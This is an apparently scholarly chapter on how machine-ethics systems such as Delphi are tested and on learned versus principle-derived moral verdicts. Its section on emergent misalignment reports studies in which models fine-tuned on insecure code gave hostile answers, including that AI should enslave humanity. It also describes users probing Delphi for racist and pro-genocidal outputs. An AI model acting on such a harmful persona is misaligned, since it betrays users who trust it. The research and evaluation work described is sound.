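The usual first test of a trained system is to count how often it matches the labels of randomly chosen held-out cases. Delphi matched 92.8% of the labels. But the same people wrote the training and held-out cases, followed the same instructions, and dropped the same kinds of awkward case. Any habit of theirs appears in both sets, so a system that has learned the habit instead of the moral difference still gets a high score.

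Suppose that 95% of the wrong actions in a collection contain a harsh word such as "screamed", and only 5% of the acceptable ones do. A system that checks only for harsh words will score 95% on held-out cases. Now suppose that among the messages it classifies in use, 40% of the wrong actions contain a harsh word and 30% of the acceptable ones do. If wrong and acceptable actions are equally common, the system is right $(0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 55\%$ of the time, barely better than guessing. Researchers call such a pattern a *shortcut*. It fails when a distribution shift weakens the link between the word and the label.

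Delphi had learned some shortcuts. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, report that it labelled violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral, presumably because "violently" had mostly appeared with attacks on people. It also made the opposite mistake, which is more alarming. It labelled genocide as wrong but genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay, an error Jiang and colleagues attribute to innocent phrases that usually accompany good actions.

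### Holding out whole kinds of situation

A better test keeps whole kinds of case out of training. If a collection covers twenty kinds of situation, such as debts, weddings and illness, the builder can train on nineteen, test on the twentieth, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. The gap between the score on these tests and the score on randomly held-out cases shows how much the system depends on having seen similar cases.

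The gap can be large. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi to detect hate speech on a dataset that people had built in four rounds. In the first round, they invented posts to fool an existing detector. In later rounds they altered those posts, adapted hateful material from the internet, and wrote about a group that somebody had assigned to them. After fine-tuning on 100 posts from the first round, Delphi scored 86.3 out of 100 on new posts from that round, but 71.1, 66.3 and 65.1 on the other three. (The score is macro F1, which gives the hateful and the harmless class equal weight.)

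As a remedy, they trained the system on 100 posts from every round, which raised the last three scores to 81.2, 79.8 and 77.4. This training set was also four times as large, but the score on the first round rose by only 2.5 points, which suggests that the new kinds of post helped more than the number of posts. However, once all four rounds are in the training set, a builder can't use any of them to test how the system will handle a fifth.

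For a language model, the test cases should also be newly written, since pretraining may have included older ones.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Next, the builder can test the system on pairs of contrast cases, in which one morally relevant detail reverses the correct verdict. Both members have to be right for the pair to count. If a system is right 92.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability

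$$0.928^2 \approx 0.861$$

and all four members of a group of four with probability $0.928^4 \approx 0.74$.

The pairs are useful because real errors are not independent. A system that ignores the changed detail gives both cases in a pair the same verdict, so it gets exactly one of them right. It therefore judges 50% of the paired cases correctly but never both cases in a pair. Such a system can still score 92.8% on ordinary held-out cases if few of them depend on that detail.

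Parts of the ETHICS dataset come in groups of this kind. For example, it is reasonable to expect one's boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from the justice task and counted a group of four as correct only if Delphi got all four cases right. It got 55.6% of the groups right on the regular test and 43.3% on a harder one, where guessing would get about 6%. If errors were independent, 55.6% of groups would correspond to about 86% of single cases, since $0.86^4$ is about 0.55, so the same performance can look good or mediocre depending on whether one counts cases or groups.

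The builder also needs pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, where the verdict should not change. Delphi often failed this test. It called practising drums at 12:00 or 12:15 okay but at 12:30 rude. It called killing a cute bear wrong but made an exception for an ugly one. It also called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" okay.

The tests need both pairs of cases that differ in an irrelevant detail and pairs that differ in a relevant one. A system that calls everything wrong will pass every test where the detail is irrelevant, and a system that changes its verdict whenever any detail changes will pass many of the tests where it is relevant. Someone also has to make a moral judgment about which details are irrelevant. For example, half an hour makes no difference to drumming at noon, but it might at ten in the evening.

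### What a test without errors proves

Imagine that a system makes no errors on 300 cases drawn at random. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

so the builder can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases, and it would take about 3,000 clean cases to get it down to 0.1%. A single error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

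All of this holds only for cases drawn the same way as the 300. Suppose that one case in a thousand involves a patient who cannot speak for himself, and that the system gets all of these wrong. A sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If a hospital then uses the system on a ward where a fifth of the patients cannot speak for themselves, at least a fifth of its verdicts will be wrong, even if it made no errors on the test.

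The calculation also works only if the cases are independent. Three hundred sentences made by putting thirty names into ten templates are much closer to ten cases than to 300, because an error on one template is likely to recur with every name. The builder can use a test set for this purpose only once. If the first run turns up four errors and the builder corrects them, a clean second run on the same 300 cases shows that the corrections worked on those four, but it is weak evidence of how the system will handle new ones.

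### Telling the same story differently

Several experiments from 2026 apply the test with irrelevant details to language models on a large scale. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum used for Scruples. The posts date from the first three months of 2025, so the models were less likely to have trained on them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the moral conflict intact in every one. Four models then chose among the forum's five verdicts.

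The rewritten posts fall into three groups. Some had a trivial edit, such as an added sentence about the weather. Some had a new point of view, either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's jargon. The rest had a remark that might sway a reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. For comparison, the second column gives the share of unedited posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree.

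| Model | Unedited, three runs | Trivial edit | New point of view | Persuasive remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

On average, trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and the three runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the changes as mostly noise. This slightly understates the models' sensitivity to the edits. A flip means that one new run differed from the usual verdict, while the second column counts any disagreement among three runs. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a single new run will differ from it 10% of the time, but three runs will disagree 27% of the time. Flips should therefore be compared with a lower rate than the one in the second column. For GPT-4.1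 at least, trivial edits clearly had some effect.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. Most of this effect probably comes from dropping the forum's language, and with it the conventions that the models had learned from the forum, rather than from the models judging "I" and "she" by different standards. Verdicts still changed for 21.3% of the posts that stayed in the first person and only replaced the forum's own question with "Am I at fault?", compared with 27.3% of the third-person posts. The instructions also changed along with the posts.

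The effects of changing only the instructions support this reading. Requiring the model to explain itself before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the model received only the post and no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. These figures come from a sample that gave four kinds of verdict equal weight. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame only the other person, and those are the hardest to change, so the overall rate would be lower. Even so, testing a system with one set of instructions doesn't reliably show how it will behave when deployed with another.

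It is less clear whether persuasive remarks should affect the verdict, because some of them are evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", for example, should count for something. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" should have no effect, but it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points.

Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts, so reasoning helped little if at all. Running each case several times gives some warning, since verdicts that vary from run to run are also more likely to flip when somebody rewrites the post. But the correlation was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, so repeated runs would miss many of the fragile cases.

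### Distractions and moods

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) went further by adding material unrelated to the case. They were following psychologists who had reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and removed anything that might excuse bad conduct, such as a death in the family. A prompt might describe a foul smell, continue with the word "Later", and then present a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run.

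They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small open models, and measured how much the probability of an answer changed. When one option was clearly right, an unpleasant text lowered that option's probability by an average of 30 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, the most affected model. Compared with a neutral text, the drop was at most 9 points for any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having any irrelevant text before the question, unpleasant or not.

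The mood did affect Gemma-3-4B's judgements. On 500 situations from Delphi's Norm Bank, unpleasant texts raised the probability that it would answer "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and by 53 compared with neutral text. On longer posts from Reddit, the probabilities moved by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction. Images had similar but weaker effects.

These figures do not show how often the model's answer changes. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the model still chooses it, while a smaller fall from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the answer. A builder who needs to know how many decisions would change has to count them separately.

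Shaw and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3-4B reason first made little difference, and its reasoning sometimes cited the distraction as evidence that the person might be in a bad mood. Larger models were only slightly less affected overall, although GPT-4.1's judgments changed less than those of the small models. Shaw and colleagues also suggest cutting a prompt down to the core facts before asking for a decision. That seems more promising than asking a model to ignore the rest, but they did not test it, and it requires knowing which facts are core.

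*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tests whether adding an emotion to a case changes how models judge it. GPT-5.1 rewrote everyday situations to begin with a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse", and seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. On 4,678 disputed situations from Social Chemistry, pleasant emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and unpleasant ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed less, rising by 0.12 with pleasant emotions and falling by 0.24 with unpleasant ones.

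One can object that feelings are not irrelevant. Remorse suggests that someone knows they did wrong, and the models did tend to rate remorseful narrators more favourably. A second part of the experiment mostly avoids the objection. It uses 1,008 claims from the justice task of ETHICS, in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. Every claim in a group got the same emotion, so the reasonable ones should still come out ahead. The percentages show how often they did not:

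| Model | Pleasant emotion | Unpleasant emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

A more capable model is the only remedy this experiment supports, and it seems to work well. Builders who fine-tune a small model to save money should run this test before relying on the model.

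Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the Social Chemistry situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a pleasant one and 4.07 with an unpleasant one, so their ratings did not follow the models' pattern. But one rater's average fell by 0.26 with unpleasant emotions and another's rose by 0.85. Four people who differ this much are too few to show how people in general respond. Each rater also rated all three versions of every situation, and may have noticed that only the emotion had changed.

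### What Delphi got wrong about people

A system can also pass a test overall but fail for one group of people. To check Delphi for this, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so they counted any output that disagreed with a sentence as an error. The test needs no annotators because it relies on this principle, which the testers had to bring from outside the labelled cases.

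Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105, each time denying people a right. This overall rate obscures large differences between kinds of identity. For identities defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people, the rate was 6.07%, almost five times the overall rate. It was 2.96% for continents and regions of origin and 1.81% for countries, with North Korea among the worst. For gender and sexual orientation it was zero.

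Some of these errors may be misreadings. A statement that "people from North Korea have the right to" do something can be read as a claim about the law there, in which case "no" may be accurate. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the error rate fell to 0.2%. The remaining errors, including some about homeless people, are harder to excuse as misreadings.

Members of the public found worse failures through Delphi's website, which received more than four million queries, many from people trying to get outrageous answers. Allen and Karlan write that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts out of it. Delphi also classed spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms and conditions before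 asking anything.

No one could have predicted this from a random sample, because the visitors did not choose their questions at random. They looked for weak points, shared the ones they found and tried variations. Even with an error rate of 1%, four million questions would produce 40,000 wrong answers, and people pass on the worst of them. Before release, a builder can imitate such visitors by paying people to look for questions the system gets wrong.

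The researchers used the attacks as training data. They selected 78,131 queries from the website, many about gender, race or other identities, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers. The answers of the retrained model, Delphi+, contradicted 0.68% of the human-rights sentences, about half as many as before. For wealth and class the rate fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. For religion it rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. That increase involves only a few sentences, but it shows why the whole test has to be run again after retraining.

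Delphi+ and Delphi performed equally well on the usual test, held-out cases from the Norm Bank, even though one made twice as many errors about human rights as the other. Jiang and colleagues also tried combining Delphi with written moral rules. This raised accuracy on hostile queries from the website by 3.7 percentage points but lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0.

### When bad examples spread

All the tests so far concern moral cases, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in areas that its training examples did not cover. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change, first reported in 2025, in language models fine-tuned to write computer code with security holes that the users in the examples had not asked for. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure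 code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model might say that AI should enslave humanity.

This is called *emergent misalignment*. In a control experiment, the requests said that the insecure code was for a security course. Training on the same code then mostly left the model's other behaviour intact, so the code alone was not responsible. The pattern that seems to spread is harming someone who trusted the model.

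A few labels can select an outlook that a model already has, and these experiments show that the outlook can be a harmful one. Training a model to call harm wrong is presumably much safer than training it to do harm, as the experiments did. But suppose that a company fine-tunes a model on its past decisions, which treat misleading elderly customers as acceptable. The model might learn only that misleading those customers is acceptable, or it might learn that deceiving people in general is. Held-out decisions from the same company would not show which it had learned, because both patterns fit them.

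Researchers still disagree about why the effect is so broad. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Others think that the bad examples activate a character, or *persona*, that the model picked up in pretraining. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad examples leads to much the same internal change, and that this broad change is more stable and gives a lower loss than one confined to the task. If so, training would produce general misconduct because it is easier to learn than misconduct confined to the task.

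The persona account has passed the most direct test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the hidden space of Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, one can remove its contribution from the hidden values $h$ by calculating

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Removing the whole set of directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the original model, which had seen no bad examples, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Erosion is a hard way to explain the second result, because there had been no fine-tuning to cause it. But the evidence comes from one model, and erosion may still contribute elsewhere.

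The same experiments rule out some simpler remedies. Editing the model's weights after fine-tuning did not remove the disposition. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects, which one might expect to dilute them, made the broad misalignment worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, hoping the model would learn a narrower change, but found none that clearly improved its behaviour elsewhere while fitting the training examples equally well.

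They also used a model's hidden activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This result is more useful for testing than their other one, because a builder could use such predictions to choose which questions to ask first. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) takes a similar view of the cause and investigates whether the spread is surprising given which texts the original model represents as similar.

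The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can get quite different misalignment scores when the judge or the threshold changes, and that the usual score does not distinguish a malicious model from one that has become worse at answering. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misconduct separately and pairing every harmful training set with a harmless one of the same form. A company worried about its past decisions could make a similar comparison on a small scale by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on corrected versions of those decisions and asking both copies questions unrelated to its customers.

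## What is lost when judgments are not derived from principles

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display in a shop because they want a new one and expect to get away with it. A trained system would almost certainly call this wrong. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, reach the same verdict by deriving it from principles.

They start from the thief's *action plan*, which is the action together with the reasons that the thief thinks justify it. Let $W(a)$ mean that person $a$ wants an item on display in a shop, $E(a)$ that $a$ can get away with stealing it, and $S(a)$ that $a$ steals it. The plan is

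$$W(a) \wedge E(a) \;\Rightarrow_a\; S(a)$$

where the arrow means that $a$ takes the reasons on the left to justify the action on the right. Kim and colleagues then apply a principle from the tradition of Immanuel Kant: whoever takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. The plan is therefore permissible only if this statement is true:

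$$\Diamond_a P\Big(W(a) \wedge E(a) \wedge S(a) \wedge \forall x\,\big[W(x) \wedge E(x) \;\Rightarrow_x\; S(x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that" and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". In words, the thief must be able to rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could steal while the thief still gets away with it. But if they all stole, shops would install security, and the thief would no longer get away with it. The statement is false, so the theft is wrong.

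A trained classifier might instead return a probability of 0.97 that the theft is wrong. Someone who disagrees with the derivation can challenge one of its premises, for example by asking shop owners whether they really would install security, but the score has no premises to challenge.

The derivation also treats like cases alike, because $x$ stands for anybody. Kim and colleagues doubt that a network can do this reliably. They cite an old argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that anyone who can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary". A system of mere associations, on this argument, may manage only one. Similarly, anyone who sees that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary for no reason can see that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane for no reason.

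A builder can make a trained system ignore names, but nobody can list every other irrelevant detail in advance. Even deriving judgments from a principle guarantees consistency only once someone has settled the facts. Two people who disagree about whether a shopper "can get away with it" will derive different verdicts from the same principle.

### A verdict without a reason

When a program derives a verdict from principles, the steps that produce the verdict also justify it. A system trained on labelled cases can reach the right verdict through a process that does not justify it, so it may be unable to supply a justification.

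When a case is easy, people can supply the reason for a judgment themselves. Anyone can check that 7 × 13 = 91 without knowing how a machine found the factors, and anyone can find a good argument against stealing watches after a classifier has labelled it as wrong. But people mostly want help with hard cases, where they can't check the answer independently. If an ethics committee can't agree on a treatment and the system gives it a score of 0.8, the committee learns roughly how other people judged similar cases. That is some evidence, but it doesn't explain why those people judged as they did.

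Another reply is that a system can explain itself. According to Charisi and colleagues, Anderson and Anderson's program can justify preferring one action by citing the cases it learned from. A language model can generate a paragraph of reasons. However, Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that a system may give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect its internal processing. Such a paragraph can still justify the verdict, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it is little use for an appeal, because a nurse who refutes it may get the same score with a different paragraph, whereas refuting a premise of a derivation removes the verdict's support.

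### From what people judge to what is right

The most fundamental objection to learning ethics from observation goes back to David Hume: facts about how things are do not by themselves imply how they ought to be. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, put it as a rule about arguments. If a conclusion $c$ is normative ($N$) and rests entirely on the premises $p$ ($G$), then at least one of the premises is normative:

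$$Nc \wedge Gc \rightarrow Np$$

The condition that $c$ rests on the premises excludes a logical trick. "Few people tell the truth" implies that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. That conclusion contains the word "ethical", but the premise doesn't support the claim that deception is ethical.

The premise "nine of these ten people called the theft wrong" is a fact about ten people, so it doesn't follow that the theft is wrong. More data of the same kind will not establish that either. Spizzirri notes that someone who prefers one option to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case.

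A builder could make the argument valid by adding the premise "machines ought to have our values", but Kim and colleagues think this premise is plainly unacceptable. Most people cheat a little, and nobody wants machines to copy that. People do not even want each other to have all the values they observe in one another.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. Trainers could try to avoid this by showing the machine only good behaviour, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that its norms would then come from the trainers' own principles, which the trainers should state and defend.

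Hume's rule that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" is a strong objection to copying what people do or prefer. It is a weaker objection to learning from moral labels, because an annotator who writes "wrong" under a description of a theft is making a moral claim, not reporting a habit or a taste. If the builder accepts such claims as premises, the inference to a new case may be weak, but it doesn't break the rule, because it goes from "ought" to "ought".

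The builder still needs a reason to accept the annotators' claims. For clear cases, the modest assumption that careful people who agree are usually right would be enough. Kim and colleagues reject a similar assumption in Anderson and Anderson's work, which relied on the intuitions of professional ethicists. They say that nobody can evaluate the assumption without first identifying valid principles in some other way, and that anyone who has those principles may as well use them from the start. They add that experts disagree, and that experiments have found that ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's.

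The experiments are a good reason not to give ethicists' labels extra weight. The rest of the argument would also rule out trusting the senses, since nobody can test them without using them. Yet people reasonably trust their eyes, because one look confirms or corrects another. The philosopher W. D. Ross, whom Anderson and Anderson follow, made this comparison when he called the convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics". Kim and colleagues reply that Ross's theory involves mysterious non-natural properties. But Rawls also started from considered judgments, and his method does not depend on such properties.

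Moral theory relies on cases too, even when it claims to rely on logic. Another of Kim and colleagues' principles forbids interfering with someone's ethical action plan without their informed consent. They show that it allows pulling back a pedestrian who is about to step in front of a car, although it seems at first to forbid this. The pedestrian plans to cross *if no car is coming*, and the rescuer plans to stop the pedestrian if one is, so the reasons for the two plans never apply together and the plans do not conflict. The solution is neat, but if the principle had condemned the rescue, Kim and colleagues would surely have changed the principle.

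Their derivation also needs a normative premise. "The thief's plan is inconsistent" implies "the thief ought not to steal" only if people ought not to act on inconsistent plans. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to convince readers of the Kantian tradition behind this premise. So learning from labels and deriving from principles both start from moral claims that somebody has to accept. The derivation's advantage is that its claims are written down, so people can dispute them.

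### Certificates and the human standard

Society certifies things that can do harm, such as aircraft software, and explicit rules make this easier. *Model checking* examines every possible run of a program for violations of a formal requirement. Charisi and colleagues describe a robot controller that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and chooses the action that least violates the ranking. A model checker could prove that such a robot never chooses an action marked as harmful when an unmarked one is available. Charisi and colleagues think it is hard to certify that a learned system meets any requirement, and that learned systems are therefore probably unsuitable for critical uses.

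However, the robot's controller depends on other components to mark the actions. If one of them fails to detect a child behind a box, the robot may hit the child even though the proof is valid. Those components usually have to learn from examples, so a certificate for the rules leaves much of the difficulty unresolved.

Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, reply that the demand for proof is unreasonable. Kant and John Stuart Mill would disagree about many actions, so one can prove an action moral only according to a particular theory. They also argue that machines need only do as well as people, since nobody can prove that a doctor will never do wrong.

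They do offer some guarantees. One is a formula for the number of labelled cases $m$ that is enough to keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

$|H|$ is the number of different functions that the system could learn. The formula assumes that one of them is correct, that the system fits every training case, and that later cases come from the same source. METHAD, the medical adviser, has 54 weights. If each weight can have only ten values, $\ln|H|$ is about 124, and an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence requires about 1,270 cases. METHAD's designers had 69. For Delphi's 11 billion parameters, even with only two possible values each, the formula requires about 76 billion cases. Far fewer may be enough in practice, as Shaw and colleagues say, but the formula would no longer provide the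 guarantee. Testing on held-out cases can put an upper bound on the error rate with far fewer cases, and it works for a model of any size.

Shaw and colleagues also propose a network of learning agents that adjust to one another. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s view and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its trust in agent $j$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)$$

Three agents that trust each other equally and rate an action's wrongness at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 will end up at 0.5. Shaw and colleagues prove that such agents converge if they communicate often enough. But the proof doesn't show that the rating they agree on is correct, and agents that all start with the same mistake will keep it.

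The human standard is their best argument, but it involves more than an error rate. If two doctors each misjudge 1% of cases independently, a patient who consults both will get two wrong judgments only once in 10,000 cases. A second copy of the same trained system usually repeats the first copy's mistake, in every hospital that uses it. People also have to qualify before they may make serious decisions, and they can lose the right to make them. Machines held to the human standard should be subject to the same conditions.

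### When the labellers share a prejudice

In the earlier version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues suggest that someone who believes in objective moral truth could defend crowdsourcing by comparing it to averaging many people's guesses, a comparison Talat and colleagues reject. Whether averaging helps depends on how good the individual judges are. If 101 people judge a case independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance.

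Majorities have often been wrong about moral questions. Kim and colleagues mention that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of the late 1830s voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. A system trained on those delegates' judgments would have learned their prejudice as if it were true. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi has this weakness, which is why they want to add principles of justice.

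Judgments derived from principles can also be unjust. The delegates at the convention wrote their prejudice into the constitution as a general rule. A program that derived its verdicts from that rule would have been as unjust as one trained on the delegates' opinions, and more consistently so. People correct a prejudice by comparing it with another of their beliefs, such as that a government needs the consent of the governed, and then giving up one of the two. Ordinary training does not do this. If the labels include both a statement that everyone deserves equal treatment and a contemptuous judgment of a homeless man, the system lowers its loss by matching both.

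Spizzirri argues that a set of values, whether learned preferences or written principles, becomes dangerous once it stops changing in response to the world it governs. One example is an assistant that has to get its users' consent. At first, "consent" simply means that the user approves. Later, the assistant builds such a rapport with its users that they approve of things they would otherwise have refused, and it is no longer clear that approval amounts to consent. Spizzirri doubts that new preference data can solve this, because people would still express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

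Labelled cases seem able to capture a newly noticed wrong sooner than written rules can. People can see that something is wrong with a particular manipulation before they have a word for it, and they can label it "wrong" at once. A written rule about consent would stay the same until somebody reworded it. But new labels help only if the builder keeps collecting them and retrains the system.

### Who answers for the verdict

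Talat and colleagues argue that systems like Delphi are "unsafe at any accuracy". They see ethics as a continuing public argument in which people dissent from accepted norms and sometimes change them. A system trained on past judgments relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to argue with it, which they compare to populism without democracy. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgments, but they don't know or control how the system uses them. Talat and colleagues say this produces a supposed common sense that no individual holds or has to defend. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but someone who wanted to challenge a moral prediction hidden inside a larger system would have little information to use.

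Jiang and colleagues have responded to several of these criticisms, including the claim that a system which outputs moral verdicts can't be merely descriptive. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the survey reports that people think something is bad, whereas Delphi outputs that it is bad. Delphi's website warns people not to take its outputs as advice, but the warning doesn't accompany outputs used by other programs.

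Jiang and colleagues have a better reply to the objection about disagreement. Talat and colleagues had said that conflicting judgments can't be the basis for a consistent moral system. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers nearly always start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, much as scientists start from conflicting measurements. But they admit that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way these philosophers require. So the reply justifies collecting diverse judgments, but doesn't show that Delphi has turned them into a coherent view.

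Jiang and colleagues also agree with part of the criticism. They oppose using Delphi as a moral authority, and they write in their 2025 paper that it is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. But they point out that software already makes decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and that regulation and human supervision are not enough to prevent all the harm. Talat and colleagues would rather have safety features like seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. That is good advice where such features exist, but a program that moderates messages has to make judgments that a seat belt doesn't, such as whether a message is a threat or a joke.

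The point about accountability is right, but it does not favour derivation. A program that proves theorems about duty is no more an agent than a neural network, and nobody can blame either. People can hold the hospital responsible for using either program, and the hospital can let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The nurse could appeal a derived verdict by disputing a premise, but appealing a score would mean persuading the reviewer to judge the case afresh. The reviewer would then have to supply the reasons that the system could not.

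### What derivation costs

Deriving verdicts from principles requires choosing the principles first. Charisi and colleagues warn that this settles old philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way. Jiang and colleagues prefer the bottom-up approach partly because it leaves less to the researchers' own values, though researchers still choose what to collect and how to describe it. Even a small choice between principles can change the verdict. Kim and colleagues adopt the principle of maximising total well-being, and mention in a footnote that one might instead maximise the well-being of whoever is worst off. If one treatment plan gives two patients 10 and 1 units of well-being and another gives them 5 and 4, maximising the total favours the first plan, while maximising the well-being of the worse-off patient favours the second.

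Principles can conflict. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, which sets "it is wrong to lie" against "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones". Spizzirri says the instruction "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. A strict ranking resolves conflicts, but often badly. A robot that always puts "do no harm" above "do not damage property" would have to let a house burn down if saving it meant bruising someone's arm. Labelled cases avoid this problem because annotators can judge one white lie without ranking honesty and kindness in general.

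A system that follows principles also has to interpret their terms. A robot cannot follow "Do no harm" until it has a way to determine whether an injection, an insult or a missed meal is harm. Charisi and colleagues note that a builder can implement such a term only in a reduced form, with one fixed interpretation. The alternative is to teach the system what counts as harm from examples, in which case the top-down system also learns from labelled cases.

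The wording of a plan matters as much. A thief might plan to steal only during power cuts. If power cuts are rare, shops might not add security even if everyone followed this plan, so it could pass the test that the watch thief's plan failed. Kim and colleagues could probably still condemn it for interfering with the shopkeeper's plans, but they would need another principle to do so.

A valid derivation can end in a verdict that hardly anyone accepts. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian while another car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will die or be seriously injured, which is certainly inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans. If the driver brakes, the car behind may hit the driver's car. But the driver can rationally believe that a crash is avoidable, "even if this is improbable", so braking passes the test and the driver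 should brake.

That sounds right for this case. But the test depends only on whether a crash can be avoided, so it gives the same answer when the vehicle behind is a minibus full of children and the chance of a deadly crash is 99%. The principle of maximising well-being can't prevent this, since it is used only to choose among actions that pass the other tests. Most people would rightly want to revise the test, but they would be using a judgment about a case to correct a principle.

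### What better methods can recover

Some of the losses depend on the kind of system. Guarini's network is small enough to test on every possible input, and one can prove from the signs of a fuzzy map's weights that a patient's refusal never counts in favour of treatment. Neither check is possible for a large language model. Accountability depends on the institution that uses the system, and correcting a shared prejudice depends on whether anyone re-examines the labels.

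Other losses are inherent in learning from labels. Any set of labels fits many functions that disagree about new cases, so a learned verdict never follows from the labels the way a conclusion follows from its premises. Better training can make the verdict more likely to be right, but it can't change this. We also need a reason beyond the labels themselves to trust the people who wrote them.

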